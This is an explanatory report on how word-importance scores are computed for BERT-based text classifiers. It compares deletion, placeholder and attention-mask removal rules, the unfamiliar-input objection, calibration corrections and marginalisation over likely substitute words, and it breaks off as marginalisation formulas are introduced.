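# Word importance in transformer text classifiers: deletion, marginalisation and hierarchical methods

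## What a word importance score is

A word importance score, or attribution, is a number that measures how much a word or phrase counted for or against a given label when a model classified a text. If a classifier labels a film review as positive, the scores might be large and positive for "superb", negative for "slow" and close to zero for "the". Researchers compute these scores because modern text classifiers return a label and a probability but no reasons. Much of this research is based on BERT, a 2018 Google model whose smaller version has 110 million learned numbers, and nobody can work out the reason for a label by reading those numbers directly. Language models are also now used in health, commerce and law, where a person affected by a label may well want a reason.

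Many methods produce these scores, and they often give inconsistent results for the same input and the same model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) starts from this observation and examines six of the methods on an older and a newer BERT-based classifier. The methods often measure different quantities under one name, so disagreement does not necessarily mean that most of them are broken. Telling these quantities apart requires some knowledge of how the classifier processes a text.

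### From text to label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a transformer, a neural network that represents a text as a row of vectors (lists of numbers) and revises each vector, layer after layer, using all the others. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. The tokenizer also places a special classification token, CLS, in front of every text. Each token then receives a starting vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks which text the token belongs to when the input is a pair of texts.

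In each of the twelve layers that follow, self-attention computes, for every position, a set of weights over all positions in the text and uses them to blend their vectors into a new one. BERT's attention runs in both directions, whereas a token in the GPT models can draw only on the text to its left. The vector at "bad" in "not bad overall" therefore soon includes information from both neighbours, and after a few layers no vector represents one word alone. This mixing makes it difficult to use attention weights as importance scores. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, gives it as the likely reason why attention weights are not, in general, a reliable guide to what a prediction was based on.

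The label comes from the CLS position. Its final vector, C, goes into a classification layer that holds one weight vector W_k for each label k. Multiplying the two gives a single number per label, the logit z_k = C · W_k, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A word can thus affect the label only through what attention carries, over twelve layers, to the CLS position.

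For a label with probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. They are 0 when p is one half, positive when the label is more likely than not, and have no upper or lower limit. With only two labels, positive and negative, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. The choice between log-odds and probability affects importance scores because softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1. A fall in log-odds from 0.5 to −0.5 takes the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 and flips the label. An equal fall from 5 to 4 takes the probability only from 0.993 to 0.982, so a score based on probability would be very small.

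BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, on books and Wikipedia, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model learns to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. This makes BERT a masked language model, which can propose likely substitutes for a missing word. Fine-tuning then adds the classification layer and adjusts all the parameters on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues point out that the mask token never occurs during fine-tuning.

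### Words and pieces of words

Readers want scores for words, but the model works on tokens, which may be only pieces of words. *DePass* (2025), which presents an attribution method for language models, gives the example of "Catalonia", which the tokenizer splits into "Catal" and "onia", and notes that scores may disperse across such pieces. Papers combine these scores in different ways. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's pieces because its attribution method is additive, and adding keeps the total the same. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages, though it combines tokens into whole sentences rather than words. The choice can change a word's score considerably. If a word's two pieces score +3 and −2, the word gets +1 by adding, +3 by taking the maximum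 and +0.5 by averaging.

Some methods based on gradients (the sensitivity of the output to tiny changes in the input) return one number for each entry of a token's vector, which means 768 numbers per token in the smaller BERT. These must then be reduced to a single score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the two usual ways of doing this, which are the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The L2 norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token counts for a label or against it.

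All these conventions combine scores already computed for each piece. A removal method can instead remove all the pieces of a word together and measure the effect once. The result generally differs from the sum of the separate effects. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "unkind" into "un" and "kind", and that a classifier's log-odds for the positive label are −2 with both pieces, +2 for "kind" alone, 0 for "un" alone and 0 for an empty text. Removing "un" moves the output from −2 to +2, a score of −4. Removing "kind" moves it from −2 to 0, a score of −2. These scores sum to −6, but removing the whole word moves the output from −2 to 0, a score of −2. The sum is different because each separate removal also removes the effect of combining "un" with "kind", so the sum counts that effect twice.

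The two calculations agree only if each piece has the same effect whether or not the other is present, and there is little reason to expect that in real models. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) studied how language models handle words with negative prefixes and suffixes. On a sentiment task, the affixes that turn a neutral or positive root negative received high scores, and the models combined information from the pieces of a word to reach the right inference. The same point applies to methods that replace words instead of deleting them. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) computes the joint contribution of two tokens by averaging over pairs of substitutes, weighted by how likely each pair is, rather than by adding two single-token scores.

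### Four choices behind every score

A word importance score of −1.5 has no definite meaning until we know how it was computed. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) unified 26 existing methods and found that three choices fully specify each one: how it removes features from the input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the many possible measurements in a score. They take the features as given. In text, a feature could be a word piece, a word or a phrase, so the unit is a fourth choice.

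A word importance score measures a change in the classifier's output, so the first step is to choose which output to measure. The options include the probability of the label, its logarithm, the logit, the log-odds and the loss, which is a penalty for being wrong. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a word can raise a label's logit without making the label more likely. The loss depends on the true label as well as the prediction, which changes the meaning of the score. When the classifier is wrong, a word that pushed it towards the mistake is correctly scored as supporting the predicted label, and a loss-based score also correctly marks it as harmful because it made the prediction less correct.

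The unit may be a token, a word, a span (a run of adjacent words) or a sentence. The "unkind" example shows why scores for one kind of unit do not determine scores for another.

The removal rule defines what it means for a word to be absent. BERT has no setting for ignoring a word, so a researcher can cut the word out, replace it with the mask token or a zero vector, hide it from attention, or draw a substitute from a language model. Each option gives the classifier a different input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's score as the logit on the full input minus the logit when the token is replaced by a stand-in for absence. It adds that this difference is meaningful only if inputs with such gaps resemble those in training, because otherwise the classifier is extrapolating when it computes the second logit.

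The context is the set of other words present when the effect is measured. A word's effect in the full text can differ from its effect when it appears alone, and a method can measure either one or average the effect over many partial texts. A text of n words has 2^n subsets, so three words give eight and twenty words give more than a million. Covert and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as a function that assigns a value to every subset. This function is too large to show to anyone, and a score per word is one way to compress it. LIME and Shapley values, two widely used methods, differ from simple deletion mainly in how they compress it.

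An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much importance scores can depend on the reference, the input that the actual input is compared with. Take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so that the output is 1. If both inputs are 0 in the reference, each gets half the credit. If the first is 1 and the second is 0, the second gets all the credit. Both calculations are correct, and the model and its prediction are the same in each.

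From cases like this, Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Their July 2026 taxonomy gives a fair picture of how the field now groups its methods, with four main families. Shapley methods treat the inputs as players who share a payoff. Path methods, of which integrated gradients is the standard one, sum the output's gradient along a route from a blank input to the real one. Gradient and backpropagation methods work back through the network from the output. Perturbation methods, which include LIME, alter the input and record what changes. Five choices account for most of the differences across the families: what absence means, what the reference is, which path the calculation follows, which altered inputs count as near the original, and what quantity the method must conserve as it passes credit back through the network. The paper ends with a ten-item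 checklist of what to report when publishing scores, including the output, the unit, the reference and the meaning of absence. Sarpong and Commey also warn that scores over tokens and scores over words are not comparable unless the author states the grouping.

Word importance is easier to define for a classifier than for a chatbot, because a classifier has one output to explain, whereas a chatbot produces its answer token by token and each token becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions. When every earlier token could receive credit for the next one, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. Finding which words of the question mattered would require a different calculation, with the generated tokens held fixed.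 For a classifier, Nguyen specifies the log-probability of the label as the output to explain and the input features as the only candidates for credit. Nguyen notes that the result still depends on the task and on the standard of evaluation.

### The example: "not bad overall"

This report compares the methods using an invented sentiment classifier, which labels the text "not bad overall" positive. The table gives the classifier's log-odds and probability for the positive label on the full text and on every subset of its words.

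| Words present | Log-odds for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | −1 | 0.27 |
| bad | −3 | 0.05 |
| overall | 0 | 0.50 |
| not bad | +2 | 0.88 |
| not overall | −1 | 0.27 |
| bad overall | −3 | 0.05 |
| not bad overall | +2 | 0.88 |

The output here is the log-odds, the unit is the word, and an absent word is deleted while the rest keep their order. The context, meaning which other words are present, is not fixed, so one table can give several different scores for "bad".

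### Without the word, with another word, or by itself

People conflate three questions when they talk about a word's importance, and these questions can have different answers. One is what the classifier would do without the word. For "bad" in "not bad overall", this means comparing the classifier's output on the full phrase with its output on "not overall", a fragment that hardly anyone would write.

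A score can also measure how the classifier's output changes when a different word fills the same place, as in "not good overall" or "not long overall". Suppose a review calls a film "a complete waste of time". Deleting "time" leaves a broken phrase, and the output may shift. But replacing it with nearly any plausible word ("money", "talent", "effort") leaves the verdict unchanged, so the choice of "time" over its alternatives mattered very little. Both results are valid, because deletion tests whether the classifier needs something in that position, while substitution tests how much the writer's choice of word matters.

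"Not bad" may push the classifier towards "positive" only because of the words around it in this review, or it may do so almost anywhere. To measure what the phrase does by itself, a researcher can feed it in alone or average its effect over many possible surroundings. The average is more useful for understanding what the classifier has learned in general, but less useful for explaining why this particular review got its label.

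### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two standards for judging explanations such as word importance scores. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a classifier has learned to call a review positive whenever a certain director's name appears. Faithful scores would put the weight on the name, but many readers would take that for a fault in the method. Scores that put the weight on "superb" would be more plausible but unfaithful.

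Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Scores that help people work better are not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights contain no information about how the model arrived at its label.

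The same reasoning applies to human annotations. DeYoung and colleagues collected passages that annotators had marked as the evidence for a label, and the annotators agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.71 on film reviews). A match between such passages and a method's top-scored words is evidence of plausibility, but it does not establish that the model relied on those words.

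Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because they cannot observe the reasoning that the scores are supposed to match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls this an open validation problem. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful or not. They argued that any explanation simplifies and so must fail on some inputs. Madsen and colleagues split faithfulness into two conditions. The scores must predict what happens when somebody intervenes on the input (agreement), and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention (validity).

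Three proxies recur in the literature on text classifiers. The deletion test, which DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness, removes the top-scored words and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls:

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the top-scored words)

A large fall counts in the method's favour. The keep-only test, or sufficiency, keeps only the top-scored words and measures how much of that probability is left. Both tests give the existing model incomplete texts, so the probability may fall partly because the input is unusual. The retraining test, known as ROAR for "remove and retrain", is meant to address this. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester removes the top-scored features from the data, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether accuracy drops further than it does after random removals of the same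 size.

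## Deleting a word and choosing what takes its place

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out. For word i of a text x, the score is

score_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

where f is the output under study, such as the log-odds for "positive". A positive score means that the output falls when the word goes, so the word supported the label. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, far fewer than the 2^n runs that all its subsets would need.

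Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published an early version of this method in 2008, for classifiers of any kind. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes it as comparing a model's prediction with its average prediction when one feature takes other values, so strictly it replaces a value rather than deleting it. Later work on text, including *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, adopted the 2008 paper's practice of measuring the change in log-odds.

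Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied deletion to neural networks that grade film reviews. They trained three recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word after another, on sentences with five grades of sentiment. Their score is the relative change in the loss S = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label:

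importance = (S without the word − S with the word) / S with the word

The paper's formula reverses the subtraction, but its tables follow the sign given here. Because of the division, a word's importance depends heavily on the network's initial confidence. If a deletion takes p from 0.99 to 0.5, the importance is 68, but if it takes p from 0.6 to 0.5, it is only 0.36. The word "masterpiece" averaged 104 in the most accurate of the three networks and 3.3 in the simplest. Li and colleagues suggest that the better design focuses more sharply on sentiment words, but higher confidence on the full sentences would also increase the difference.

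A word has negative importance, with a minimum of −1, when deleting it improves the prediction. The most accurate network did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, without "bonehead" (−0.82). It also did better on a negative review without "revelatory" (−0.90), which the reviewer used to praise one performance in a film they found flat. Each word usually expresses the opposite of its sentence's overall sentiment, and the network had not learned how the rest of the sentence reverses or outweighs it.

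### Why "bad" supports a positive label

For "not bad overall", which has log-odds of +2, leave-one-out gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Log-odds | Score in log-odds | Score in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | bad overall | −3 | +5 | +0.83 |
| bad | not overall | −1 | +3 | +0.61 |
| overall | not bad | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives "bad" a score of +3 because it keeps "not" in the text. It compares "not bad overall", which has log-odds of +2, with "not overall", which has log-odds of −1. Here "bad" turns a mildly negative fragment into mild praise, even though "bad" by itself takes the log-odds down to −3. If the classifier simply added −1 for "not" and −3 for "bad", the score for "bad" would be −3, so the positive score reflects something the classifier has learned about the two words together.

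The three scores sum to 8, although the whole text raises the log-odds only from 0 to 2, so leave-one-out scores are not shares of the output. On their own, "not" contributes −1 and "bad" contributes −3. Their combination adds another 6, which is counted twice in the sum, as happened with the pieces of "unkind".

### Redundant words

When two words provide much the same evidence, leave-one-out makes the opposite error and scores both too low. Suppose that a review's log-odds of being positive are 3 with "great" alone, 3 with "superb" alone, and 3.2 with both. Deleting either word lowers the log-odds from 3.2 to 3, so each word scores 0.2. A reader would conclude that neither word matters much, although the classifier predicts "positive" entirely because of these two words.

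Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with the expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. If the first value is hidden, the result is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant, and by the same reasoning so does the second. They conclude that a sound method must measure a feature's effect across all subsets of the other features, which is the idea behind Shapley values. Robnik-Šikonja, whose own software includes both approaches, describes it in *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* and warns that the fast one-at-a-time method "might miss explanations expressed redundantly in the model".

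Removing part of an input can also understate its influence in real classifiers. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a text encoder that chooses among answer options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. One version of Laya chose correctly on 86.4% of 951 synthetic questions. Its accuracy was 83.8% without the descriptions and 85.3% with letters in place of the names. Judged by removal alone, neither part matters much. Khan and colleagues then moved each name onto another option's description, so that they conflicted. The model chose the option with the correct name on 58.8% of the questions and the one with the correct description on 33.1%. The names strongly influenced the model's choices, but removing them could not reveal this because the descriptions filled in for them.

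Deleting several words at once can reveal redundancy. Li and colleagues trained a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Such a search would find "great" and "superb" together, but it does not measure how much each word in the set contributes.

### What can stand in for a missing word

So far, "deleting" a word has meant cutting it out and closing the gap. Papers use at least five other ways to remove a word, and each gives BERT a different input. The table again uses the text "not bad overall", with "bad" as the word to remove. Positions start at 0, which is the classification token.

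| Removal rule | What stands in the place of "bad" | Position of "overall" |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting out | Nothing | Moves from 3 to 2 |
| Padding token | A token meant to fill up short texts | Stays at 3 |
| Zero vector | A token vector of zeros | Stays at 3 |
| Unknown-word token | A token for text outside the vocabulary | Stays at 3 |
| Mask token | The token that marks hidden words in pre-training | Stays at 3 |
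| Attention mask | "Bad", hidden from all other tokens | Stays at 3 |

Deleting a word leaves only ordinary words in the input, but it makes previously separated words adjacent. It also gives every later word a new position vector, which can affect hundreds of words in a long review.

Programs process texts in batches of equal length and use the padding token to fill up the shorter ones. The attention mask normally hides this token, so a classifier is not used to processing it in the middle of a sentence. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* calls its baseline "zero" erasure. The name is confusing because the zero refers to the padding token's position in BERT's vocabulary, and the token has a vector of its own.

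A true zero vector has every number set to zero. If the researcher zeroes only the token's part, the position vector remains, so the place isn't blank. An advantage of this rule is that it allows partial removal. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies a token's vector by a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.25, which is impossible with a whole token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a related approach by Zhao and Shan, who mask token vectors at random, with a probability that depends on each token's score.

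Replacing a word with the unknown-word token keeps the other words in position and marks that something is there. This token is rare in BERT's input, because the tokenizer can split most rare words into known pieces. The mask token is much more common in BERT's pre-training, but *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* leaves it out of its comparison on the grounds that a token absent from fine-tuning will "obviously" cause trouble. The mask token's vector in "not [blank] overall" may also include BERT's prediction of the missing adjective, so the word may be only partly removed.

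The attention mask removes a word inside the network. In each layer, the researcher sets the attention weights on that word to zero and rescales the rest so that they again sum to one. The other positions can then no longer attend to the word, and every token keeps its position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method for larger language models because cutting a token out would shift positions and require tokenizing the text again.

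The scores of +5, +3 and 0 come from deleting words. If the same classifier gave log-odds of +0.5 when a mask token replaced "bad", the score for "bad" would be +1.5 instead of +3.

### The objection that incomplete texts are unfamiliar

A common objection to all these rules is that they score a word using the classifier's output for a text with a gap, when the classifier was trained on few or no such texts. A network's output on an unfamiliar input can change for reasons unrelated to the missing word, so the score mixes the word's contribution with the effect of the gap.

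*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* claims more specifically that networks tend to give lower probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, which inflates the scores of unimportant words. In its example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, a fall of 1.75 in log-odds, which is large for a comma.

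The gap can raise or lower scores. If any gap lowered the log-odds for "positive" by 1, the scores for the positive label in "not bad overall" would be +6, +4 and +1 instead of +5, +3 and 0, and the neutral word "overall" would seem to matter. In a negative review, where the researcher wants scores for the negative label, the same gap would make every score smaller by 1. The ranking of the words would be correct in both texts, but the sizes of the scores would be wrong. If the effect of a gap varied with its position, the ranking could be wrong as well.

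The comma example is inconclusive, because the classifier may really have used the comma. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) describe the general problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When performance drops after features are removed, either the features were informative or the altered input was too unlike the training data, and the drop alone isn't enough to tell which. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information the classifier needed was therefore still in the photographs, and most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the input. This doesn't establish that deleting one word from a sentence has an effect of similar size.

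In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept the worry but reject this argument for it. They point out that, for one trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the drop. The model might have given another output if it had been trained on such inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

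A small simulation by Hooker and colleagues supports this reply. Each example consisted of 16 numbers, only four of which contained any trace of the label. Removing the other twelve quickly hurt the performance of a trained linear model, whereas a retrained model lost nothing until some of the informative four were removed too. All 16 numbers shared a source of noise, however, and a model can use the twelve to subtract that noise from the other four. The trained model may therefore have relied on the twelve, in which case removing them disrupted a calculation it performed, and the early damage was not the false alarm that Hooker and colleagues take it to be. Retraining measures what a model can still learn from the remaining data, not what the original model used.

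Hase and colleagues argue that the real problem is social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned if it gives people a different kind of information from the kind they expect. They say people expect importance scores to show how the model learned from its training data to treat words as evidence. When an input is unlike anything in that data, the model's output depends heavily on other factors, such as the random numbers with which training began. Scores calculated from such outputs partly reflect these factors.

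Their example is a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, the researcher replaces it with the mask token, which always leaves a lone mask token as the input. That input never occurred in the dictionary, so the classifier's output for it is arbitrary, and every score subtracts this same number. Suppose that two training runs produce classifiers that agree on every real word and give "decent" log-odds of +1. If the first classifier gives a lone mask token −1 and the second gives it +2, "decent" scores +2 with the first and −1 with the second, so whether the word appears to support or oppose the positive label depends on the training run.

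How widely this argument applies depends on its claim about expectations, which Hase and colleagues do not support with a survey. An engineer whose classifier receives damaged text every day may want to know exactly how it handles a gap, including any random influences. The argument is sound for a customer who only wants to know why a review got its label.

### A comparison of five removal rules

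Some removal rules may produce less unfamiliar inputs than others. Hase and colleagues tested five: cutting tokens out, replacing them with the zero vector, replacing them with the mask token, hiding them with the attention mask, and marginalisation, which averages the classifier's outputs over likely substitutes for the missing words. They used SST-2, which consists of film-review phrases and sentences, and SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs labelled according to whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. On each dataset, they trained ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type with longer pre-training, using a different random seed for every copy. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Because the rules all removed the same proportion of the text, they attributed differences in accuracy between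 rules to how unfamiliar the inputs were.

The mask token and the attention mask did best. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI, and by up to 2.42 and 4.72 points on SST-2. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Cutting the word out, the rule behind most simple leave-one-out scores, was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2. The mask token's success counts against the view that its absence from fine-tuning must cause trouble. Long exposure to the token in pre-training may well help.

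Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule, which is odd for a method designed to produce natural text. The experiment's design may partly explain the gap. For the other four rules, Hase and colleagues made ten random deletions per text and took the majority verdict. Marginalisation was so slow that they made only one deletion per text and drew ten samples of substitute words for it. The majority vote is a large advantage because the ten versions together cover nearly the whole text. With half the tokens deleted each time, the chance that a given word is missing from all ten is about one in a thousand.

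Accuracy is also a poor measure of naturalness for this rule in particular. If "superb" is missing from a review, a language model may fill the gap with "terrible". The resulting sentence is normal and the classifier correctly labels it negative, but this counts as an error. When 80% of a text is missing, the language model has very little context to guess from, and it was pre-trained with only 15% of the tokens hidden at a time. The poor result is good evidence against marginalising over most of a text, but not much evidence about replacing one word.

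Hase and colleagues do not think any rule solves the problem. They propose counterfactual training, which makes incomplete texts familiar to the model. Each training batch contains each of its examples twice under the same label, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. They tested this with BERT on SNLI for all the rules except marginalisation, which required too much computation. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the rules shrank to at most 2.23 points, the largest being between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed. Counterfactual training with the attention mask lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

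That is a small drawback, but the method has two others. It explains a new classifier, so it cannot explain a label that an existing one has already produced. It also teaches the classifier to give the original label when the deciding words are gone. For example, a copy of "not bad overall" without "bad" is still labelled "positive", and a classifier trained on enough of these copies may start to treat words as evidence for a label they did not support before. Hase and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee to remove the influence of the random seed.

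### One missing word or half the text

Even the mildest of these tests removed a fifth of the tokens, while leave-one-out removes one word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose when one word is deleted, when one word is replaced with BERT's suggestions, and when the inputs are samples made by LIME. LIME derives scores from many random deletions, each removing half the tokens on average. They tested the classifiers on film reviews (SST), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and a reading-comprehension task with long passages (MultiRC).

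| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | about 20 | 24 | 299 |
| Accuracy on full texts (%) | 87.83 | 90.92 | 69.10 |
| Loss with one token deleted (points) | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Loss with one token replaced (points) | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Loss on LIME's samples (points) | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that deleting a single word hardly disturbs a classifier, and they question whether leave-one-out needs natural substitutes. The comparison between deletion and replacement supports them. Replacing the word with a plausible one reduces the loss by only 1.32 points on SST, 0.06 on e-SNLI and 0.86 on MultiRC, whereas it should avoid most of the loss if the unnaturalness of the text were causing serious damage.

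Accuracy, however, changes only when a label flips, whereas an importance score depends on the whole change in the output. In the comma example, the fall from 0.979 to 0.890 gives the comma a substantial score, but it would not affect the accuracy in the table because the review stays positive. The small losses in accuracy show that single deletions rarely make a classifier's output nonsensical, but deletions could still shift the output enough to make a neutral word look important.

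The large losses on LIME's samples are also ambiguous because half a text contains less information than a whole one, so some loss is expected. Hase and colleagues' training method improved accuracy on heavily cut texts by as much as 22.9 points without restoring any words, so a good part of such losses can come from the model's unfamiliarity with cut texts. Together, the two studies suggest that the objection is serious for methods that remove many words at once and much weaker for leave-one-out.

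Leave-one-out has a different problem on long texts. In MultiRC, where passages average 299 tokens, one deletion lowers accuracy by about one point, probably because few single words in a long passage are indispensable. Most scores are therefore small, and small differences are easily obscured by quirks of a particular model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open language model can explain the behaviour of a closed one, found that deletion scores agreed moderately between models for sentences, with a median agreement of 0.451, but only at 0.168 for single words. The comparison can't show whether the lower agreement for words comes from noise or from models really differing more in how they use words than in how they use sentences.

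### Correcting the output instead of the input

Recent work has tried to repair a classifier's outputs on incomplete inputs without retraining it. In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) focus on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8. They show that models often lose this property on altered inputs and prove that the loss makes explanations worse. Their method, ReCalX, adjusts the probabilities for such inputs without changing the original predictions. They tested it on image models, so its value for text is not yet known. A longer paper from the same year, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), extends the theory and treats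 calibration as a precondition for reliable explanations of this kind.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, address the tendency of gaps in the input to push predictions towards one particular label. They measure this bias by comparing how often a model chooses each label on intact and on incomplete inputs. Their correction, MCal, replaces the unchanged model's logits z with Wz + b. They train W and b on pairs of intact and incomplete inputs, aiming to make the corrected output for the incomplete input match the model's own label for the intact one. A classifier with two labels needs only six parameters for this correction, and any local optimum of the training problem is also a global optimum.

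In the imaginary case where every gap lowers the log-odds by 1, adding 1 back restores the scores of "not bad overall" to +5, +3 and 0. But a correction that only rescales the log-odds and adds a constant can repair the size and sign of leave-one-out scores, not their order. If a gap after "not" does more harm than a gap at the end of the sentence, the correction cannot adjust for the difference because it does not take into account which gap produced the logits.

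Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the questions, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and replaced up to 90% of the words with a placeholder. Across the three kinds of data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the model's design did. Separate corrections for different proportions of missing words worked better than a single correction. Replacement methods, which for text meant removing tokens, gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing values increased the bias in some models for tabular data, so using it to hide an input isn't necessarily neutral. The evidence that MCal improves the importance scores themselves comes mainly from brain scans, so for text this benefit is less well established than the reduction in bias.

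### Newer models

Hase and colleagues ranked the removal rules using BERT and RoBERTa, and newer encoders differ in ways that affect several of the rules. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) notes that ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, strips out padding before it processes a batch. Depending on the software's settings, a padding token that replaces a word may therefore be removed, which amounts to deleting the word, or be processed as an ordinary token if the program does not mark it as padding.

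ModernBERT also limits attention in most of its layers. In the large version that Khan and colleagues studied, every third layer connects all positions, and the others connect each position only to the 64 on either side. Deleting a word from a long text moves the words after it one place closer to those before it, which brings some words that were just out of range into range. The attention mask avoids this because every word keeps its position.

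Blocking attention can also hide a word or phrase in some layers and leave it available in others, which editing the text cannot do. Khan and colleagues did this with the option names in Laya, which is built on ModernBERT. They blocked the connections from each option's marker, the position where the model computes that option's score, to the option's name. In a sample of 320 questions where names and descriptions conflicted, blocking these connections in only four of the 28 layers cut the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. On questions without a conflict, accuracy barely changed, at 90.0% against 90.3%.

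For larger language models, the choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion about whether importance scores are faithful. *ICE* (2026) tested scores in several languages, once by deleting words and once by replacing them with text retrieved from elsewhere. For GPT-2 in Hindi, the faithfulness rate rose slightly, from 65.4% with deletion to 68.8% with retrieved text. For Llama 3.1 in Hindi, it dropped to 35.1% with retrieved text, low enough for *ICE* to class the scores as "anti-faithful".

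## Averaging over the words that could have stood there

Deleting a word or replacing it with a placeholder gives the classifier a text that hardly anyone would write. In 2020 two groups proposed filling the position with ordinary words instead. A masked language model such as BERT supplies candidate words and a probability for each. The researcher runs the classifier on the text with each candidate in turn and averages the outputs, weighted by probability. The original word's score is the difference between the output on the original text and this average.

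Harbecke and Alt (2020) named their version OLM, short for occlusion and language modelling, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. Siwon Kim and three colleagues presented the other version, input marginalisation, in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*.

### One average and two scores

Let f(x) be the classifier's probability for the label on the original text x. For the word in position i, both methods compute the same average:

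m_i = Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) × f(text with w in position i)

Here p is the language model's probability for the word w when a mask token hides position i. The original word is one of the candidates. The language model cannot see it, but gives it whatever probability the context supports, and often that is the highest of all. The two methods then compare f(x) with the average in different ways:

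OLM: score_i = f(x) − m_i

input marginalisation: score_i = log-odds of f(x) − log-odds of m_i

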